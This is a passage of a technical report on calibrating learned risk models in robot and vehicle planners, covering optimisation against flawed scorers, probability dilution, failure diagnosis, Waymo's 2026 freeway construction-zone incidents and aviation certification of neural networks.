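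The benefit of more candidates also depends on how well the training data cover the actions the planner might choose. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, trained video models on recordings in which a simulated robot mostly took one default action. They measured regret on a scale where the best available action scores 0 and a random one scores 1. When 5% of the recordings showed other actions, raising the number of candidates from 16 to 128 cut regret from 0.45 to 0.30, but when only 0.5% did, regret went from 0.75 to 0.77. The 22% of decisions with the most accurate-looking video, on a standard measure, had an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest, so realistic video was not a sign of a good decision.

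*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) provides the best evidence that a learned safety model can stay reliable when a planner searches against it. A simulated robot had to reach a series of goals without entering hazardous areas. It used a network that predicted the distance to the nearest hazard, trained on roughly a million recorded steps that included many violations. With a safety margin of at least 0.1 metres, a violation soon followed 0.04% of the steps where the model classified the main planner's plan as safe, and 3% of the rest. The gap was similar for two other planners, which tried about 390,000 action sequences at every step.

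Between 93% and 98% of violations came after plans that the model had already flagged as unsafe. The system had no fallback, so it continued anyway, and between a fifth and a quarter of episodes ended in a violation. On the easier task, adding a margin of half a metre reduced the share of the main planner's episodes that ended in a violation from 57% to 7%. A margin gives some protection against selection, because a dangerous plan then needs a larger error to look safe.

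### The controller changes its own data

Selection can cause errors even if the robot meets only familiar situations, but it can also lead the robot into unfamiliar ones. In one of Bakshi and Bose's drawer runs, hard search moved the arm into a part of its workspace that the scorer rated highly but the training data never covered. In almost every task where hard search did harm, the scorer ranked candidate plans less accurately in the states the search reached than in those the copied policy visited. An error in ranking ordinary plans can therefore lead to out-of-distribution error a few steps later.

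People's reactions can have the same effect. Suppose the company recorded its training data with a cautious controller that crossed only when the nearest person was at least four seconds away. The model has learned how people walk when the robot waits for them. A new controller that crosses when the nearest person is two seconds away will make some people stop and others step aside, perhaps into the robot's path. The model can be perfectly calibrated on the recordings and still have no information about these reactions, because the old controller never provoked them.

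Even correcting the model changes the data, because the robot then makes different crossings. Suppose the model correctly predicts a risk of $10^{-7}$ for half of the robot's crossings, but predicts $5\times10^{-7}$ for the other half, where the true risk is $2.9\times10^{-6}$. The overall occurrence ratio is 5, so an engineer multiplies every predicted risk by 5. The second group's predicted risk rises to $2.5\times10^{-6}$, which is above the limit, so the robot stops making those crossings. The first group's rises to $5\times10^{-7}$, which is five times too high. The occurrence ratio for the crossings the robot still makes is therefore 0.2, but the engineer can find this from the old recordings only by replaying the controller's new decisions on them.

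Actions also affect how accurately a robot can estimate its own position. In *Belief-Space Planning with Planner-Conditioned Estimator Error under Intermittent Observations*, Donley and Moore (2026) study an aircraft landing on a ship's deck. A separate program, the estimator, calculates the aircraft's position from its sensors but does not receive the planner's commands. If the planner pitches the aircraft up, the deck can leave the camera's view, and the estimate then drifts in a direction that depends on the manoeuvre. They prove that an estimator's error can average zero given the estimator's own information and still be predictable given the planner's commands.

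They tested this in 16 sets of matched simulated landings, using an artificial estimator with a built-in bias. For forecasts more than two seconds ahead, a planner that assumed an average error of zero underpredicted the error by a factor of 5.7, compared with 1.3 for a planner that modelled the effect of its own commands. The planner that modelled its commands landed successfully 8 times and the other 6 times, too small a difference to show that it was safer.

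With a more realistic estimator, the error model's accuracy varied during the approach. One version reduced the average prediction loss by 2.3%, but the improvement came from the fast, distant part of the approach. Close to the deck, where accuracy matters most, it did 3% worse than assuming an average error of zero. The aircraft passes through both sets of conditions as it lands, so an average over the whole approach hides the poor accuracy near the deck.

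Training data can also come from the planner's own runs. Bakshi and Bose applied half of their 500 synthetic drawer labels to runs in which the planner had searched against an earlier scorer, and the return with hard search rose from 504 to 834. Kim and colleagues got a similar benefit by recording actions that their data lacked. With 300 of these recordings, regret at the lowest coverage level fell from 0.73 to 0.29, while 300 more from the original source reduced it only to 0.38.

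### When more uncertainty lowers the computed risk

Widening an unreliable forecast can lower the computed risk. This effect, called probability dilution, first drew attention among people who track satellites. Serfling and colleagues suspected that it occurred in their corridor.

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, analyse the standard calculation for two objects in orbit that are about to pass each other. Tracking data give an estimated miss distance $D$, with a Gaussian error of standard deviation $S$ in each direction. The objects collide if their centres come within a combined radius $R$. When $S$ is much larger than $R$, and $D$ is not too many times larger than $S$, the computed probability is approximately

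$$P\approx\frac{R^2}{2S^2}\,e^{-D^2/2S^2}.$$

As $S$ grows, the exponential factor rises because a collision becomes more compatible with the data, while the first factor falls because the same total probability is spread over a larger area. The computed risk peaks at $S=D/\sqrt2$ and then falls. The next table uses a combined radius of 10 metres and an estimated miss distance of 200 metres.

| Standard deviation of the error | Computed collision probability |
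|---|---|
| 50 metres | $7\times10^{-6}$ |
| 140 metres | $9\times10^{-4}$ |
| 1 kilometre | $5\times10^{-5}$ |
| 30 kilometres | $6\times10^{-8}$ |

According to Balch and colleagues, a NASA group monitored every pass with a computed probability above $10^{-7}$ and treated those above $4.4\times10^{-4}$ as high risk. Under those thresholds, this pass would be high risk when the error is 140 metres, but the group would stop monitoring it if the tracking became bad enough.

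The problem is most obvious when two satellites are going to collide. If $S$ is ten times $R$, the computed probability can't exceed 0.5% whatever the data show, so the analyst will always be at least 99.5% confident that they will miss. Balch and colleagues call this false confidence. They prove that whenever a probability distribution is used to express uncertainty about a fixed fact, some false statement has a high chance of receiving a high probability. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) treats dilution as a special case.

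Their remedy is to draw an uncertainty region around each satellite and manoeuvre if the regions overlap. Worse tracking makes the regions larger, which leads to more manoeuvres instead of fewer. They show that this rule caps the risk of collision at a level the operator chooses.

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, accept the diagnosis but propose a different remedy. A confidence distribution looks like an ordinary probability distribution for the miss distance, but its intervals must contain the true distance at their stated rate over repeated measurements. They simulated 100,000 sets of measurements at each of several noise levels for two satellites that just collide, with a combined radius of 2.00 and a true miss distance of 1.99. The standard method's confidence in a miss rose with the noise. The confidence distribution gave more than 95% confidence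 in a miss for only about 5% of the datasets. In one example, with a measured distance of 5.00 and an error of 2.50, it gave 22% confidence in a collision, while the standard method gave about 5%.

A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *the false confidence theorem and bayesian reasoning* objects that there is no paradox. If we know almost nothing about two satellites, a low collision probability is correct, because very few pairs of satellites collide. The contributor also finds the theorem unsurprising, because before a shot is fired, almost any small circle on the wall is unlikely to contain the bullet hole, including the one that turns out to contain it.

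The two sides judge collision probabilities over different groups of satellite pairs. The objection considers all pairs with similar data, and across these a low probability can be well calibrated if the assumptions about where satellites usually are match reality. Balch and colleagues are concerned with the few pairs on a collision course. If the tracking is poor, nearly all of these will receive a low probability, and an operator who acts only on high probabilities will miss them.

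For a controller, the second concern matters more. Cunen and colleagues note that experienced satellite analysts treat a high computed collision probability as a warning but don't treat a low one as a guarantee of safety. A chance constraint, by contrast, allows an action when the computed probability is low. If mud covers a delivery robot's camera and its forecasts become very wide, the robot should slow down even if the planner computes a low collision risk.

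### Dilution in a crowd

In Serfling and colleagues' simulation, a robot had to drive 36 metres down a corridor among pedestrians who walked along or across it and avoided the robot as they would any other object. The corridor had no landmarks, so the robot's estimate of its position drifted. The researchers ran each combination of overconfident and inflated inputs at least 100 times. The table shows the results for the densest of three crowds.

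| Pedestrian forecasts | Position estimate | Average predicted risk per time step | Time steps within collision distance | Runs that reached the goal | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | Overconfident | 0.09% | 4.82% | 87.72% | 47 s |
| Overconfident | Inflated | 0.04% | 5.31% | 47.25% | 47 s |
| Inflated | Overconfident | 1.59% | 4.06% | 95.41% | 57 s |
| Inflated | Inflated | 0.76% | 4.83% | 67.33% | 47 s |

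The planner underestimated the risk in all four cases, by a factor of about 2.6 even in the most cautious one. With either kind of forecast, inflating the uncertainty in the position estimate roughly halved the predicted risk, and far fewer runs reached the goal. In the sparsest crowd, at least 98% of runs succeeded with every combination, so the drop in success depended on crowding.

The fall in predicted risk fits the researchers' explanation, dilution, but they didn't test it separately from other explanations. They inflated the position uncertainty by changing the noise settings of the robot's position estimator, which could also have made its estimates less accurate. The paper is also inconsistent about the chance constraint. Its problem statement implies a risk limit of 5% per time step, but its rule for discarding paths, read literally, discards only those with a risk above 95%. If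 the code used 95%, the constraint would have discarded almost nothing, and only a softer penalty on risk would have steered the robot away from people.

The synthetic miscalibration was especially strong in the inflated forecasts, which multiplied the variance of a pedestrian's position by 1.2 at each step. If this compounds over the 40 forecast steps, as the paper's formula implies, the variance grows nearly 1,500-fold. Serfling and colleagues also report that earlier studies of chance-constrained planners often found fewer collisions than the limit allowed, so these planners can be more cautious than required.

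### A closed-loop calibration test

Serfling and colleagues' main contribution is a way of comparing predicted risk with outcomes while the planner is in control. An assessor could extend it to cover selection and feedback as follows:

1. Fix the whole system before the test, including the number of candidate paths, the risk limit and the fallback. A change to any of these can change the model's error on the paths that the robot drives.
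2. Run the system in a simulator where people react to the robot, and later on real streets under supervision. Replaying old recordings isn't enough, because the people in them can't respond to a new decision.
3. Record the risk of the command that the robot executes. If the planner averages its candidates, compute the risk of the averaged path. Serfling and colleagues averaged the candidates' risks instead, which can be misleading. If half the candidates pass a person on the left and half on the right, each may be safe while their average goes straight through the person.
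4. Record whether a conflict occurs in the period that the stated risk covers, using the same definition of a conflict as in training. Include runs in which the robot never reached its goal. Serfling and colleagues left these out of their averages for collisions.
5. Compute the occurrence ratio for the executed commands, treating each run as one unit when estimating the uncertainty. The Brier score is a poor substitute. With both inputs overconfident, the planner in the corridor scored 0.0472, and predicting zero risk at every step would have scored about 0.0482.
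6. In the simulator, also execute candidates picked at random and compute their occurrence ratio. Start them from the same situations, so that the only difference is how the planner chose.
7. Repeat the comparison for different speeds, distances, crowd densities and forecast lengths, since errors can cancel out across the stages of a manoeuvre.
8. Check the stated uncertainty of each input. For a two-dimensional position, the squared error scaled by the stated variance should average 2. A higher average means that the input is overconfident, and a lower one means that its uncertainty is inflated.
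9. Run the test again with four times as many candidates, and then with wider input uncertainty. If the predicted risk falls and the conflict rate doesn't, the planner is exploiting errors or diluting the risk.

For the planner that chooses among 100 equally risky paths, a million simulated encounters would be enough to show that the model underestimates the risk of the chosen paths. Those paths would have about 0.6 predicted conflicts and 10 actual ones, an occurrence ratio of 16 with a 95% interval from about 8 to 30. Paths picked at random would have about 19 predicted conflicts and 10 actual ones, a ratio of 0.5.

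## Finding out which kind of error caused a failure

When a delivery robot hits someone, investigators can't tell from the collision alone whether the model made an in-distribution error, an out-of-distribution error or no error at all. Even with perfect probabilities, a fleet that meets its target can have occasional conflicts. Another part of the software may also be at fault. Investigators have to find out where things first went wrong and then compare the case with the company's data.

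### Locating the first fault

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 163 works on systems that use a learned model to predict the results of actions. It divides such a system into six stages and assigns each failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety went wrong, treating later errors as consequences. The table applies these stages to a robot that crosses in front of a street-sweeper.

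| Stage | A fault that could start the collision |
|---|---|
| Data and observations | No recording shows a sweeper turning, or the camera image arrives late |
| State and memory | The software loses track of the sweeper when it passes behind a van |
| Dynamics and imagination | The model predicts that the sweeper will stand still, although many recorded sweepers turned |
| Evaluation and planning | The forecast is right, but the risk limit covers only people |
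| Action and control | The plan is sound, but the brakes respond late |
| Feedback and update | After an earlier near-miss, the log stored the planned command instead of the executed one, and the model learned from it |

Investigators can check whether a model error affected the outcome by replaying the encounter with a corrected forecast. Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical if it changes a safety-relevant decision, such as which paths satisfy the constraint or which one the planner picks. If the planner would have crossed even with the correct risk estimate, a better model would not have prevented the collision.

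Fully attributing a failure to its cause requires records of the observations, state estimates, predicted alternatives, chosen and executed actions, and feedback. Wang and colleagues leave the cause unresolved when these records are missing, which they note is common in studies of real systems. A company therefore has to decide before a failure what to log.

The six stages don't separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution error. The first stage covers all gaps in the data, including both hazards that were too rare to appear in the recordings and hazards that didn't exist until after the recordings ended.

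### A diagnostic procedure

Investigators can separate the two errors by working through four questions:

1. Do the training and held-out data contain similar cases? If they don't, skip to question 3.
2. Does the model misstate how often those cases end in a conflict? If the occurrence ratio is clearly above 1, this is in-distribution error. The company should collect more cases of this kind, recalibrate the model for them and test it on fresh data. If the ratio is near 1, the cause is probably chance, the planner or another stage.
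3. Could the original data collection have produced the case, given more time? If so, the error is in-distribution and the sample was too small. The company should seek out or stage such cases, and rely on a runtime monitor and a fallback until it has enough. If not, the error is out-of-distribution, and more data from the same source won't help.
4. Did the planner select the case? This can happen with familiar and unfamiliar cases, so investigators should check it whatever the earlier answers. If it did, the planner needs to change.

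After an out-of-distribution error, the company also has to check its operational design domain, the written description of the conditions in which the system is meant to operate. If the domain excludes driverless sweepers, the robot needs a monitor that keeps it away from them. If the domain includes them, the company can either narrow the domain to exclude them or keep it and extend data collection to cover them. The company should widen a narrowed domain only once it has evidence from the new conditions.

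The first two questions require careful counting. Suppose a robot clips someone pushing a pram. The held-out data contain 200,000 encounters with prams and three conflicts, whereas the model predicted 0.4 conflicts in total. The occurrence ratio is 7.5, with a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 22, so the model understates the risk.

The investigators must leave out the collision that made them look at prams. If they included it, the ratio for any group with 0.4 predicted conflicts would be at least 2.5, even if the model were right.

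Investigators also have to decide what counts as similar. Searching by the model's internal features is convenient but can mislead. If the model represents a sweeper as a parked bin, the search will return thousands of bins and the case will look familiar.

Koopman warns in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that adding training data for a known problem may not fix it. He cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses. He suspects the difficulty comes from training one network to do the whole driving task, but describes this as speculation.

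### Events that the data could have contained

The hardest case to classify is an event that the data collection could have recorded but never did. Koopman's example is Powerball, an American lottery. The odds of winning the grand prize are 1 in 292,201,338, so about 99.7% of samples of a million tickets contain no grand prize winner. A jackpot of $292 million, if nobody shares it, is worth about a dollar per ticket on average, but someone estimating its value from a sample with no winner would get zero.

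Koopman contrasts this with conditions that the training data left out. If a car's training data come only from dry and wet days, a damp road lies between the two groups and a frozen road lies far from both. Although buying more tickets in the same lottery would eventually produce a grand prize, recording more dry and wet days would never provide data on frozen roads.

Koopman uses "edge case" for anything rare in the training data or missing from it, whatever the reason. He adds that any mistake without an equipment defect is an edge case by definition. This supports his argument that companies shouldn't use rarity as an excuse, but the definition is too broad for diagnosing failures. Under it, a failure would be classed as a shortage of training data even if the planner had ignored a correct warning.

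To judge whether the collection process could have produced a case, investigators need to know when and where the recording vehicles drove, which sensors they carried, and how the company chose which recordings to keep. For example, suppose a safety driver took over whenever a pedestrian stumbled, and the company left every recording with a takeover out of the training data. The process could not have produced a training example of a stumble, even though the vehicles encountered them. If the raw recordings still exist, the company can recover those cases without more driving.

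An outside estimate of how common the case is can also help. If street surveys suggest that one encounter in 1,000 involves a wheelchair user, 100,000 recordings should contain about 100 such encounters. Finding none would be strong evidence that the process excluded them. If the expected rate is one in 100,000, finding none is weak evidence because it could easily happen by chance.

### The Good–Turing estimate

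The recordings themselves contain information about how much they lack. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for extracting it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The company sorts its $n$ recorded encounters into kinds and counts the kinds that appear exactly once, $N_1$. The chance that the next encounter is of a kind not yet seen is then approximately

$$\frac{N_1}{n}.$$

To see why, remove each encounter from the sample in turn and check whether its kind still appears among the others. It will be missing only if that kind appeared once. The fraction of encounters that would have been new, given all the rest, is therefore $N_1/n$. More formally, if kind $k$ has probability $p_k$ and the encounters are independent,

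$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_1]}{n}=\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^{n-1},$$

and the right-hand side is exactly the probability that an encounter is of a new kind after $n-1$ others.

Suppose the company has 100,000 encounters and 50 kinds that appear once. The estimate is

$$\frac{50}{100{,}000}=5\times10^{-4}.$$

If another 20 kinds appear exactly twice, the 95% interval is roughly $3\times10^{-4}$ to $7\times10^{-4}$. With ten million encounters a year, the fleet would meet kinds missing from its training data about 14 times a day. It could meet its target of $10^{-6}$ only if at most one in 500 of these encounters ended in a conflict, even if no other encounters did.

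Ordinary operation could take far too long to fill the gap. If the kinds follow the power law described earlier, with an exponent of 1.5, the chance of encountering a new kind falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of the sample size. Reducing that chance from $5\times10^{-4}$ to $10^{-6}$ would take about $10^{13}$ encounters, or more than a million years of the fleet's operation.

The estimate applies only if the next encounter comes from the same distribution as the sample, so it doesn't account for a sweeper that went on sale after the sample was collected. But it does provide a baseline for detecting change. About 50 of the next 100,000 encounters should be of kinds that the sample lacks. If 200 are, and the company sorted both sets by the same rules, the conditions have probably changed.

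### What counts as a kind

The estimate depends heavily on how the company defines kinds. It is zero if the company sorts encounters only into people, vehicles and animals, because no kind appears only once, and 1 if the company records every detail, because no two encounters match. Between these extremes, the same 100,000 encounters might contain 3 kinds seen only once when sorted by type of road user, 50 when sorted by type and movement, and 2,000 when lighting and weather count too, giving estimates from $3\times10^{-5}$ to $2\times10^{-2}$.

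A useful definition separates cases that need different responses. Koopman describes two scenes that a list of objects would not distinguish, because each contains a person, a pole and a stop sign. In one, someone rests a hand on a fixed signpost, and the car should stop, let them cross and then go. In the other, a construction worker holds the sign, and the car must wait until the worker turns it to "slow".

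The classification can also depend on how investigators define the situation. A driverless sweeper may be a new product, but the recordings may include human-driven sweepers that paused and turned in the same way. If the robot would have handled those badly too, the company had relevant data and failed to learn from it. Investigators should therefore choose their definitions before a failure occurs, or at least report how the answer changes under narrower and broader ones. Otherwise, they could describe almost any failure in enough detail to make it look unprecedented.

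### Comparing old data with new

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. One version trains a classifier to tell the company's training encounters from recent ones. If the classifier does better on held-out encounters than chance can explain, the two distributions differ.

A positive result means only that something has changed. Suppose it rained in 5% of 100,000 training encounters and in 5.5% of 100,000 recent ones. Chance alone would almost never produce this gap, so the test would detect a shift. But if only the mix of wet and dry encounters has changed, the conflict rate can rise by at most 10%, which can't explain a tenfold error.

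As with conflict counts, investigators should treat whole days or streets as the units of analysis, because a test that treats every encounter as independent can find a shift between almost any two weeks.

A negative result doesn't show that nothing has changed. If sweepers now appear in one encounter in 100,000, a recent sample of 10,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. Finding one sweeper would also be weak evidence of a shift, because even if nothing had changed, a single sweeper among the 100,000 training encounters and 10,000 recent ones would be in the recent sample 9% of the time.

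Testing only the inputs can also miss a change in how outcomes depend on them. For example, pedestrians may have learned that the robot always gives way, but still look and walk as they did before until it approaches. The test might find no difference in these inputs even though forecasts of what pedestrians do next have become worse.

### Checking for selection by the planner

Investigators can check for selection by recomputing each candidate path's risk with a second model, ideally trained on different data. If the two models agree on most candidates but the second gives a much higher risk for the chosen path, the planner probably picked that path because the first model underestimated its risk. In the earlier example with 100 equally risky paths, the two estimates for the chosen path would typically differ by a factor of 18.

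A single comparison is noisy, so investigators should repeat it for many encounters. Agreement between the models doesn't rule out selection, since they may make the same errors.

If selection is the cause, the company can require a larger safety margin, train the model on the planner's runs, or have the second model check the chosen path before the robot drives it. Recalibrating on all recorded candidates could worsen the error, because the model in that example overstated the candidates' average risk. The correction would lower every estimate, including the one for the chosen path.

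### Waymo's freeway incidents

Waymo opened driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the federal road-safety regulator, gives two possible explanations, joined by "and/or". The software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or it failed to recognise the construction zone. The first would be a fault in evaluation and planning, while the second would have started earlier, in the observations, the data or the state estimate. The form's field for the cause of the defect is blank. Waymo began installing an update on 16 June that changed both recognition and priorities,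 so the update doesn't show which fault mattered more.

The problem recurred. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the later recall documents that cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026), the department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, and also cited a car that tried to pass highway patrol units slowing traffic. The department said the November incidents came after Waymo's corrective actions for those in May, and that the ban would remain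 until Waymo demonstrated an effective correction.

Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. It said that its cars had entered closed lanes because of unusual circumstances, and that no collisions or injuries had resulted (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). It also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo still had no final remedy on 30 November.

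The public record shows that cars entered closed lanes or construction zones in two states and kept doing so after a software update meant to prevent it. The 13 spring events happened on only three dates, so they provide much less independent evidence than 13 separate failures would.

Waymo had expected freeways to bring different problems. At a press event before the launch, its software engineering director, Pierre Kreitmann, said that construction and police activity can be different there, according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. But a company can anticipate a hazard without having recordings of the layouts in which its cars later fail.

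None of this shows which kind of error occurred. "Unusual circumstances" could describe closures that longer data collection might have recorded, or closures that it could never have recorded. The recurrence doesn't show which kind it was either, because the record doesn't include how many closures the cars handled correctly. Waymo also expanded its California service area in August, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) notes, so its cars may have met more closures than before.

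The record doesn't show that a predicted probability was wrong. A car's model could have correctly predicted that a lane was closed, and the car could still have entered it because the planner gave more weight to another hazard.

Classifying the error would require evidence that Waymo has not made public:

- Logs from each event, showing what the software detected, how likely it judged a closure to be, which paths it considered and how it scored them.
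- The number of similar closures in the training and held-out data before April, and how often the software recognised them.
- The rules for collecting data, including whether recording cars drove on freeways when lanes were closed and whether Waymo kept recordings in which a human took over.
- The number of closed lanes and ramps that the cars met before and after the June update.
- Replays of the spring events with the software that failed in the autumn.

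If the earlier data contained many similar closures and the software missed them more often than its probabilities implied, the error was in-distribution. If the data contained none, investigators could check the collection rules to see whether collecting for longer could have recorded any. If the logs showed that the software detected the closure but still gave the path through it the best score, the first fault was in the planner's priorities.

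## Building the safety case for certification

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A company seeking approval for a controller with a learned uncertainty model usually has plenty of test results, but they support a claim about future use only if the company can also say what kinds of cases the controller will encounter.

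### Splitting the failure rate

Suppose two delivery robots have each had five conflicts in 10 million encounters, a rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. The first robot's conflicts all happened in familiar encounters, while the second's all happened among 1,000 encounters with things missing from its training data. Both then move to a city where such encounters are ten times as common. If the first robot goes on handling them safely, its rate hardly changes, but the second robot's rises to $5\times10^{-6}$, five times the target. No one could have predicted this difference from the overall conflict rates, which were the same before the move.

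A more useful calculation separates familiar from unfamiliar encounters:

$$R=(1-u)\,a+u\,\big[(1-d)\,f+d\,g\big].$$

Here $R$ is the failure rate per encounter, $u$ is the share of encounters that are unfamiliar, and $a$ is the failure rate in familiar ones. The runtime monitor detects a fraction $d$ of the unfamiliar encounters. The failure rate is $f$ in those it misses and $g$ in those where the fallback takes over.

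Suppose the robot has completed about 6 million familiar encounters without a conflict. By the rule of three, $a$ is at most $5\times10^{-7}$ with 95% confidence. The company estimates that $u=0.001$, $d=0.95$, $f=0.005$ and $g=10^{-5}$, so

$$R=0.999\times5\times10^{-7}+0.001\,\big[0.05\times0.005+0.95\times10^{-5}\big]\approx7.6\times10^{-7}.$$

This rate is within the target of $10^{-6}$. If one encounter in 200 is unfamiliar instead of one in 1,000, the rate rises to $1.8\times10^{-6}$, although the test evidence is the same. The table changes one figure at a time.

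| Change | Failure rate per encounter |
|---|---|
| None | $7.6\times10^{-7}$ |
| Twice as many familiar test encounters, still without a conflict | $5.1\times10^{-7}$ |
| Unfamiliar share of 0.005 | $1.8\times10^{-6}$ |
| Detection rate of 0.80 | $1.5\times10^{-6}$ |
| Failure rate of 0.05 when the monitor misses the case | $3.0\times10^{-6}$ |
| Failure rate of 0.001 in fallback | $1.7\times10^{-6}$ |

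More testing in familiar encounters can't compensate for a large share of unfamiliar ones. With $u=0.005$, unfamiliar encounters alone contribute $1.3\times10^{-6}$, so the robot would miss its target even if it never failed in a familiar encounter.

### Which figures testing can supply

The company can measure $a$ directly if the test encounters come from the conditions of use and the software doesn't change. It can estimate the current $u$ from the recordings with the Good–Turing method. Next year's $u$ depends on what manufacturers will sell and where the company will operate, so the company must support any estimate of it with argument and continued monitoring.

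If the monitor detects all 59 surprises that the engineers thought of and staged, the company can say with 95% confidence that it detects at least 95% of surprises like those. The test doesn't establish the detection rate for surprises the engineers didn't think of, which are the important cases.

Showing that $f$ is at most 0.005 takes about 600 unfamiliar encounters that the monitor missed and that ended safely. By the company's figures, the fleet has 500 of these a year. Someone would have to find them in the recordings, because the monitor raised no alarm.

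The fallback is the hardest to test in use. Demonstrating a limit of $10^{-5}$ requires about 300,000 fallbacks in unfamiliar encounters without a conflict, and the fleet has 9,500 a year, so the test would take more than 30 years. The company could collect trials much faster by deliberately triggering the fallback on ordinary streets. That would test the brakes and the stopping distance, but not whether stopping is the right response to a sweeper. The company has to support the rest of the claim with an engineering argument about where the robot may go and what can reach it there.

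The company should also take care when combining the figures. If it had a separate 95% confidence limit for each of $a$, $d$, $f$ and $g$, the chance that all four hold could be as low as 80%. An estimate based on judgment has no confidence level, so it can't be included in this calculation.

A company could avoid separating familiar from unfamiliar cases by counting every conflict in ordinary operation. Three million encounters without a conflict would then support the target for the whole mix of cases met during that period. The company needs to separate them when it wants to make a claim about a different mix, such as the cases met in a new city or in a year when sweepers are common.

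### What aviation authorities ask for

Under European and American guidance for large aeroplanes, a failure condition that could be catastrophic should have an average probability of no more than about $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. The figure comes from old accident statistics. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these came from failures of the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which left $10^{-7}$ per hour for all systems together. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, so they divided this total by 100.

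For conventional software, regulators set a development assurance level rather than expecting a measured failure rate. The levels run from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Higher levels require more thorough checks that the code meets its requirements. A learned model doesn't fit this scheme well, because nobody writes requirements for its individual parameters and it will make some errors even when its developers have done everything correctly.

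The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software, worked on this problem in two joint projects. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024), the report from the second project, uses a system that finds other aircraft in camera images as its main example. It classifies what could go wrong when the system only advises a pilot and when it is part of an autonomous aircraft.

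| Loss of traffic detection | Advising a pilot | Autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| With a warning | Minor | Minor, or hazardous if another aircraft is on a collision course |
| Without a warning, nothing on a collision course | Major | Hazardous |
| Without a warning, another aircraft on a collision course | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

For large aeroplanes, the usual limits are $10^{-5}$ per hour for major failure conditions, $10^{-7}$ for hazardous ones and $10^{-9}$ for catastrophic ones. If those limits applied here, an autonomous aircraft's silent failures in the presence of a threat would have to be 100 times rarer than failures with a warning, which would require a very high detection rate.

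Cima and colleagues treat the network as a sensor with a statistical error. Let $f(x)$ be the correct output for an image $x$, $\hat f(x)$ the network's output, and $m$ a measure of the difference between them. The guarantee they want from development has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal X}\big[m(f(x),\hat f(x))\big]<E_{\text{in}}+\varepsilon,$$

where $E_{\text{in}}$ is the average error during development and $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for unseen images that shrinks as the dataset grows. The distribution $\mathcal X$ describes the images that the system is meant to encounter. Both the development data and the images in flight must be independent samples from it, and without that assumption there is no guarantee for unseen images. The inequality therefore limits in-distribution error only, and only its average.

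Cima and colleagues warn that an average can hide poor performance in part of the operating conditions. This matters a great deal when a tracker combines successive images. Suppose the network misses an approaching aircraft in 1% of images, and the system fails only if the network misses the aircraft three times in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of failure is $10^{-6}$. But if one aircraft in 1,000 is of a type that the network never detects, the probability of failure is about $10^{-3}$, even though the average miss rate has risen only from 1% to 1.1%.

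For inputs outside the specified distribution, they recommend monitoring quantities such as altitude, speed, time of day, brightness and contrast. A mismatch in any of these shows that conditions have changed, but the images as a whole can still be unfamiliar when all of them match. Correcting the brightness doesn't solve this either, because a brightened night image can still contain less information than one taken by day. They also say that developers should quantify the probability that an input is out of distribution and the monitor fails to detect it, which is $u(1-d)$ in the delivery robot's formula.

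Cima and colleagues accept that putting a simple, well-tested monitor and fallback around the network can work, but reject this design as a general substitute for evidence about the network. ASTM F3269-17, an American standard for drones, uses the design, and some engineers hope it will let them avoid certifying the network to a high level. But recognising danger may be as hard as the original task, and an aircraft that stops on a runway may be in more danger than one that keeps moving. Even a perfect monitor doesn't guarantee that the network performs its task. Cima and colleagues conclude that the network, its tracker and its out-of-distribution monitor should together get a high assurance level, which an outer safety system can't reduce.

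### Aviation rules still in preparation

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, which set general specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal applying the framework to individual areas of aviation was due in 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (AVweb, 10 September 2026) reported that comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to them or publish the second proposal. In June, EASA had also released new draft technical guidance that extends to reinforcement learning and to operations where the human user is remote or absent.

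In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes AI assurance as evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. The agency suggests that regulators ask whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the operator will detect changes in the data after deployment. These questions cover both in-distribution and out-of-distribution error, but the paper gives no numerical standard for answering them.

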